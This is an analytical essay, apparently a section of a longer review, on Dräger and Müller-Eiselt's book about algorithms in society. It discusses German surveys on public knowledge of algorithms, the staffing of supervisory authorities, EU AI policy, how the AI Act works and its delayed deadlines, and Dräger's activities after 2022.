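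The book's best illustration of the competence professionals need is Elke Stuthmann, a mathematics teacher in Hamburg. Her class of 27 uses a program called Bettermarks, which selects exercises from a database of more than 100,000 and adjusts their difficulty to each pupil's performance. Stuthmann follows everyone's progress on her screen and helps anyone who is stuck. If many pupils fail at the same exercise, she explains the material again. She also chooses some exercises herself. She doesn't need to read the code to do this, but she does need to know her subject and when to step in.

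A second, less straightforward example concerns Vivienne Ming, whose son has type 1 diabetes. His doctors wanted to calculate an average insulin dose from 21 measurements taken over a week. Ming collected far more data and wrote an algorithm that adjusted the dose to his day, and his periods of dangerously high blood sugar fell by almost half. The book treats the doctors as obstinate. They may have been, but doctors should also question a parent's program tested on one child. A competent doctor would have known how to test it, which is harder than accepting or dismissing it.

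### What Germans knew, and what they thought

The diagnosis of public ignorance rests on the survey by Fischer and Petersen, for which the Allensbach polling institute interviewed 1,221 people aged 16 and over in person between 5 and 18 January 2018. The institute used quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and occupation, and estimated the margin of error at about three percentage points.

When asked what the word "algorithm" brought to mind, 45% of respondents had no clear answer. Only 10% thought they knew fairly precisely how algorithms work, and about a third knew that employers could use them to preselect applicants. While 73% favoured banning decisions that software makes alone, only 10% wanted to ban algorithms altogether.

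Klinger (2018) argued that true competence was probably below 10%, since people were rating themselves. Answers to the open question give some support to the original figure, because 12% of respondents offered a broadly correct definition of an algorithm. But defining an algorithm as a "way to solve a problem" takes much less knowledge than understanding how a credit score works.

The ban figure warrants more caution. Interviewers first explained what algorithms were and showed respondents 16 uses, many of which were new to them. Fischer and Petersen describe most of the attitudes they measured as spontaneous reactions rather than settled opinions. Their experiment also showed that answers shifted easily. Half of the sample estimated the influence of algorithms on their lives in ten years' time before seeing the list of uses, and 48% expected it to be strong, compared with 61% of those who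 saw the list first.

Allensbach repeated many of the questions in January 2022, interviewing 1,090 people by the same method. Overdiek and Petersen (2022) compared the results in *Was Deutschland über Algorithmen und Künstliche Intelligenz weiß und denkt*.

| Answers about algorithms | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard the word | 72% | 81% |
| Had at least a rough idea how they work | 41% | 60% |
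| Saw more opportunities than risks | 18% | 21% |
| Saw more risks than opportunities | 36% | 36% |
| Undecided | 46% | 43% |
| Saw a strong influence on their own lives | 27% | 29% |

Self-rated knowledge rose by 19 points, while indecision fell by only three, which could be chance. This also weakens the case for Dräger's optimism in February 2019 about the sharp fall in undecided Germans that the Bertelsmann Stiftung had reported. Allensbach still found 43% undecided in 2022, so much of that fall probably came from comparing two different surveys.

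Knowledge seems to help people form an opinion, but only slightly. In 2022, about 40% of those with at least a rough idea of AI were undecided about its opportunities and risks, compared with about 54% of those who didn't know the term. If 19% of the population moved from the second group to the first, the undecided share would fall by less than three percentage points, which is roughly what happened. The comparison is crude because it mixes questions about AI and algorithms, but it suggests that many Germans would remain undecided even if everyone had basic knowledge.

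Being undecided about algorithms needn't be a failure. It is close to the view of Dräger and Müller-Eiselt, who hold that algorithms are neither good nor bad in themselves. People have much firmer views on particular uses. In 2022, 63% wanted humans alone to allocate nursery places, while 66% were happy for software to suggest police deployments as long as a person decided. The share who would let a computer handle facial recognition in public spaces by itself rose from 36% to 51%. Overdiek and Petersen found this high given the harm it could do, so greater knowledge and acceptance don't necessarily bring better judgement.

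The last row of the table is a better measure of whether citizens meet the book's demands, and its figures hardly changed. Most people had learned the word but didn't think it concerned them. Only 10% had ever felt disadvantaged by a computer's decision.

Knowledge of algorithms also remained unequal. The foundation's reframe[Tech] blog reported that the share of people who knew little or nothing about them fell from 31% to 17% among the most educated, but only by seven points, to 68%, among the least educated. If protection depends on people spotting bad decisions themselves, it will mostly reach the well educated.

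Wording and method affect these results considerably. In a September 2019 online survey for the Max-Planck-Institut für Bildungsforschung, 86% of 1,065 respondents aged 18 to 65 knew the term "artificial intelligence", but only 58% knew "computer algorithms", well below Allensbach's figures for "algorithm". Allensbach conducted its 2022 interviews ten months before the release of ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to what Germans know about AI in 2026.

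### Enough people to supervise?

Most citizens can't check these systems themselves, so much depends on the authorities. The book's last two demands, diversity of systems and competence in the state, are in tension because more systems require more auditors. If a thorough audit takes two specialists three months, one pair can audit four systems a year. That is enough for a single shared hiring filter, but auditing forty competing products in a year would take ten pairs, and more if every major update required a new audit.

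The public sector has the same problem. By 2019, six German states were using various forms of predictive policing. This variety limits how far any one error spreads, but a state can't simply rely on its neighbour's audit to know whether its own software works. Supervision by sector spreads specialists even more thinly, so a central agency for algorithmic competence makes most sense as a pool of experts that all the authorities can draw on.

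Germany does not appear to have closed the competence gap. Years after the book appeared, the Bertelsmann Stiftung still lists helping public administration assess the opportunities and risks of AI as a current aim. This is only indirect evidence, since a foundation may keep working on a problem that has become smaller. An authority that has to hire the vendor's own consultants to understand a product cannot yet supervise it, so a better measure would be how many specialist posts are filled and how many systems those specialists have examined.

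## Dräger's views on Europe and the path the EU took

A hiring filter made in one country can reject applicants in thirty others, so even a competent German authority would not be enough. Dräger and Müller-Eiselt briefly discuss the European side of the problem in the preface to their 2019 book, mainly by comparing different governments' plans.

### The comparison with America, France and China

Germany set up several commissions and a national AI strategy worth €3 billion in autumn 2018, more than two years after the Obama administration began its work on AI. Dräger and Müller-Eiselt add that Emmanuel Macron had already made European cooperation on AI one of his main concerns as soon as he became French president, and that China planned to invest the equivalent of $150 billion in AI projects over the coming decade.

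At face value, China's figure is more than 40 times Germany's. Per person and year, it is roughly double, since China has far more people and Germany planned to spend its money by 2025. But the $150 billion is probably a target for the size of an industry, not a budget. In a 2017 plan, the Chinese government aimed for a core AI industry of 1 trillion yuan, then about $150 billion, in 2030. If the figure comes from that plan, the authors compared an industry's target size with a government's spending.

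Their conclusion that Europe must pool its strength doesn't depend on the figure. A computing centre costs about the same whether it serves 83 million people or 450 million, so governments that each build their own pay for the same thing many times. The preface doesn't specify what Europe should pool, but the book's demand for diversity rules out pooling everything. Shared computers and data would help smaller developers compete, while a single European hiring filter would make the same mistakes in every member state.

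More money would not address the authors' main objection, that governments usually take an economic view when they act at all. A ministry that measures success by start-ups and patents will count software that filters job applicants as a success if it sells, regardless of whom it rejects. The warning about priorities is fair, but official aims are broader. The German strategy of 2018 named AI for the common good as one of its goals. The European Commission's *Europäischer Ansatz für künstliche Intelligenz* likewise aims both to make the EU a world-class hub for AI and to keep the technology trustworthy and centred on people.

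In the foundation's summary of the book, Dräger and Müller-Eiselt also argue that starting late gives Europe an advantage, because it can avoid other countries' mistakes and go its own way without treating values and competitiveness as opposites. They want Europe to give more weight to the common good than the United States does, and more to individual freedom than China does. The contrast with the United States is too simple, since the book's own model of democratic control is a law from New York.

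The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Europas digitale Innovationskraft im regulatorischen Korsett* puts more weight on competitiveness. The foundation, which is close to Germany's Christian Democrats, argues that regulation is not an end in itself and must leave room for innovation, because a state's digital sovereignty depends on the strength of its companies. Dräger and Müller-Eiselt have reason to take this seriously, because they want society to choose the goals of algorithms, and Europeans who buy all their software abroad mostly get goals that someone else has chosen. The EU can keep harmful products out of its large market, but bans won't lead companies to build useful ones.

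### Dräger's statements and the 2020 White Paper

Dräger's emphasis changed somewhat between 2018 and 2021. He first warned of software errors and, in February 2019, backed stricter oversight. He later asked for more trust in the technology.

Much of this may reflect what Dräger was responding to, first Europeans' wish for tighter controls and later a study of media coverage. His call for stricter oversight is also consistent with either passing a new European law or strengthening existing authorities.

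It is not clear what Dräger personally thought of the Commission's White Paper on AI of February 2020 or its draft law of April 2021. The foundation did respond to the White Paper, which proposed compulsory rules mainly for AI that was used both in a risky sector, such as health care, and in a risky way. Diagnostic software in a hospital could meet both conditions, while the hospital's appointment system would normally fail the second. The Commission wanted to make an exception for recruitment and treat AI used for it as high-risk in every sector.

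Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Urgent Need for Robust Trust* summarises the foundation's submission, which came out of the Ethics of Algorithms project and is not a personal statement by Dräger. The foundation welcomed the plan and said no country could deal with the issue alone. It wanted a single regulatory approach, so that vendors would face the same conditions wherever they came from. It also wanted people throughout the EU to have the same rights to obtain human intervention, receive an explanation and challenge a decision.

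The foundation warned against acting as if Europe had no relevant rules yet. Four of its twelve recommendations deal with existing rules and their shortcomings, and another five with measures that go beyond legislation. This is compatible with the book's preference for adding to existing laws. The summary does not specify whether a single European approach would mean amending those laws together or passing a new one.

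In *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*, the philosophers Metzinger and Coeckelbergh, both members of the Commission's own expert group, found the proposals unconvincing despite some good beginnings. They also asked whether the group's ethicists had merely served as a fig leaf. Their disappointment shows that the foundation did not have to welcome the document, since others who shared its concern for ethics could see it as a retreat.

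The European Commission presented its draft in April 2021, after a consultation that drew a large response. It wanted people to be able to trust AI and companies to have an incentive to develop it. In the explanatory memorandum, the Commission compared a voluntary label, rules for individual sectors, and a cross-sector law for either risky systems or all AI. It chose the cross-sector law for risky systems and added voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. The Commission had considered something close to the book's approach and decided against it.

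### How the AI Act works

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It bans a few practices, such as manipulating people in ways that cause serious harm. It also lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, school admissions and predicting whether an offender will commit another crime. Some other systems are subject only to openness rules. A company that offers a chatbot, for example, must make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine. Most remaining software is subject to few or no new rules.

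The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, document how the system works and design it so that a person can oversee and overrule it. For most uses on the list, the developer then certifies its own compliance. Public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it.

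The EU's draft AI Act provides the graded scrutiny that Dräger and Müller-Eiselt wanted, and it covers many of the same cases as their book. Müller (2022), in *Der Artificial Intelligence Act der EU*, opens her analysis of the draft with credit checks, job applications, the prospects of unemployed people and the risk that prisoners will reoffend, most of which are similar to examples in the book.

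The Act also meets much of the demand for control. An employer that uses a high-risk system to help decide about applicants has to tell them. Anyone the decision seriously harms can ask what part the system played and what the main reasons for the decision were, and anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the supervisory authority. The authority can demand the documentation and, if that isn't enough, the source code. New York's commission lacked this power. But consumer groups and researchers have no general right to inspect a system, so the book's "independent third parties" are in practice mostly public authorities.

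The Act does less to meet the book's other demands. Supervisors examine one product at a time, so ten employers can all screen applicants with the same approved filter without breaking any rule, even if it rejects the same people every time. Since February 2025, companies that develop or use AI have had to make sure their staff know enough about it, but this duty doesn't extend to the people the companies assess.

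### One law or many

The personality score that a company sells to banks, insurers, landlords and employers is the clearest case for a horizontal law. The Act treats hiring, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance as high-risk, so the developer has to meet the same standards for each. An authority that finds a fault can act for all the customers at once. Private landlords are not on the list, but the Act's ban on certain "social scores" may help their tenants. The ban includes scores that lead to worse treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. A bank supervisor or a housing authority would find this hard to forbid alone, because the harm comes from moving a judgement from one field to another.

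In *Europäisches Gesetz über Künstliche Intelligenz*, Kullas and Harta (2021) expected AI to shape almost every area of life, from health and work to consumption and the media. This breadth makes general-purpose models hard to supervise. The developer of such a model may not know whether customers will use it to write advertisements or assess patients, and no sectoral authority is responsible for the model itself. If each authority examined the model separately, they would repeat difficult work and might reach different conclusions.

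The Act therefore has separate rules for these models, in force since August 2025. Developers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. If a model could cause large-scale harm, they must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. In the book, Dräger assumed that AI handles only narrow tasks, so he had no reason to propose similar rules.

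The book's New York examples make the case for relying on existing laws look stronger. The Act applies to "AI systems", which infer from their input how to produce a result, and excludes software that only follows rules written by people. New York's school matching follows such rules, so it would probably fall outside the Act, even though school admission is on the high-risk list. The same is probably true of the formula that decided how many police officers the Bronx received.

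New York's crime forecasting software marks squares on a map, while the high-risk list covers police software that assesses individuals, so a similar system in Europe would probably avoid the strictest duties. A police law or school law can cover all three systems because it regulates what the authority does with people, whatever technique it uses. A legislator who followed the book would have started with such laws.

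Neither sectoral laws nor the Act is enough alone. Sectoral laws would cover the fixed formula but miss much of what happens between sectors, while the Act covers more of what happens between sectors but misses the fixed formula. Europe could have combined the two approaches more loosely, with common principles that each country was free to apply in its own way. Woll's *Das Rahmenübereinkommen des Europarats über KI und Menschenrechte, Demokratie und Rechtsstaatlichkeit* compares the Act with a treaty of this kind. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, drew up the treaty, and countries can meet many of its obligations through existing laws. Such a treaty fits the book's preference for existing institutions, but it would not give vendors the uniform conditions that the Bertelsmann Stiftung wanted.

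The AI Act's legal basis is also relevant to Dräger and Müller-Eiselt's complaint about economic priorities. *Menschenrechtsrisiken in KI-Systemen* (Woll, 2026) approaches AI through its risks to human rights, but the EU passed the Act mainly under its power to regulate the internal market and borrowed much of the design from product safety law. This gives the Act real force, because a company can lose access to the market. It also makes the product the natural thing to inspect, whereas Dräger and Müller-Eiselt would first ask whether society wants the product's goal at all.

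### The law in December 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order changes to it, and restrict its availability or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring were due to start on the same day, and those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing both dates because the technical standards that companies need were late. The duties would then begin by December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and by August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and the member states had to approve the change, so the dates in the adopted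 text may differ.

Such a delay reverses the book's priorities. Dräger and Müller-Eiselt wanted the closest scrutiny for software that decides about people's chances, but those uses would get the longest delay, up to 16 months compared with 12 for AI in products. Data protection and discrimination law would still give rejected applicants some protection in the meantime. This is a practical reason to follow the book's advice and strengthen existing laws, which don't have to wait for new technical standards.

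Germany's plans for supervising AI are closer to the book's proposals than the form of the Act would suggest. The federal government's bill to implement the Act gives the central role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the agency that regulates telecommunications and energy networks. BaFin, the financial supervisor, would oversee AI in the business it already regulates, and the authorities that check products such as machinery would remain responsible for those products. The Bundesnetzagentur would also run a centre to coordinate the other authorities and provide them with expertise.

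This combines sectoral supervision with part of the role set out in the book for a state agency for algorithmic competence. It also gives recruitment software a supervisor, which the purely sectoral approach did not. But the proposed centre has a narrower task than the agency in the book, which was meant to serve the whole public administration.

### Dräger since 2022

No substantial statement by Dräger about AI has turned up from the years since he joined the Kühne Foundation, so it is unclear whether he welcomes the AI Act or has changed his mind about a separate law. He did remain involved in the subject. WISE, an education summit in Qatar, listed him on its closing panel, "AI for the Common Good", on 29 November 2023. The organisers planned a discussion of lifelong learning and how to build algorithmic systems that take account of different cultures.

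Radar Africa's *11th edition of World Innovation Summit for Education ends in Qatar* reports remarks by several other speakers at the session but quotes nothing from Dräger. The remarks on European regulation came from Kolinda Grabar-Kitarović, a former president of Croatia, who credited the EU with a leading position and worried that AI could widen social gaps.

In *Responsible Globalisation*, an interview with The Philanthropist from about two years into his new post, Dräger talks about climate protection, medical research and tuition fees, but not AI. *About Me*, on his website, still mentions research into how algorithms and the internet change societies. He probably wrote that before he left the Bertelsmann Stiftung, because the same paragraph describes his work there in the present tense.
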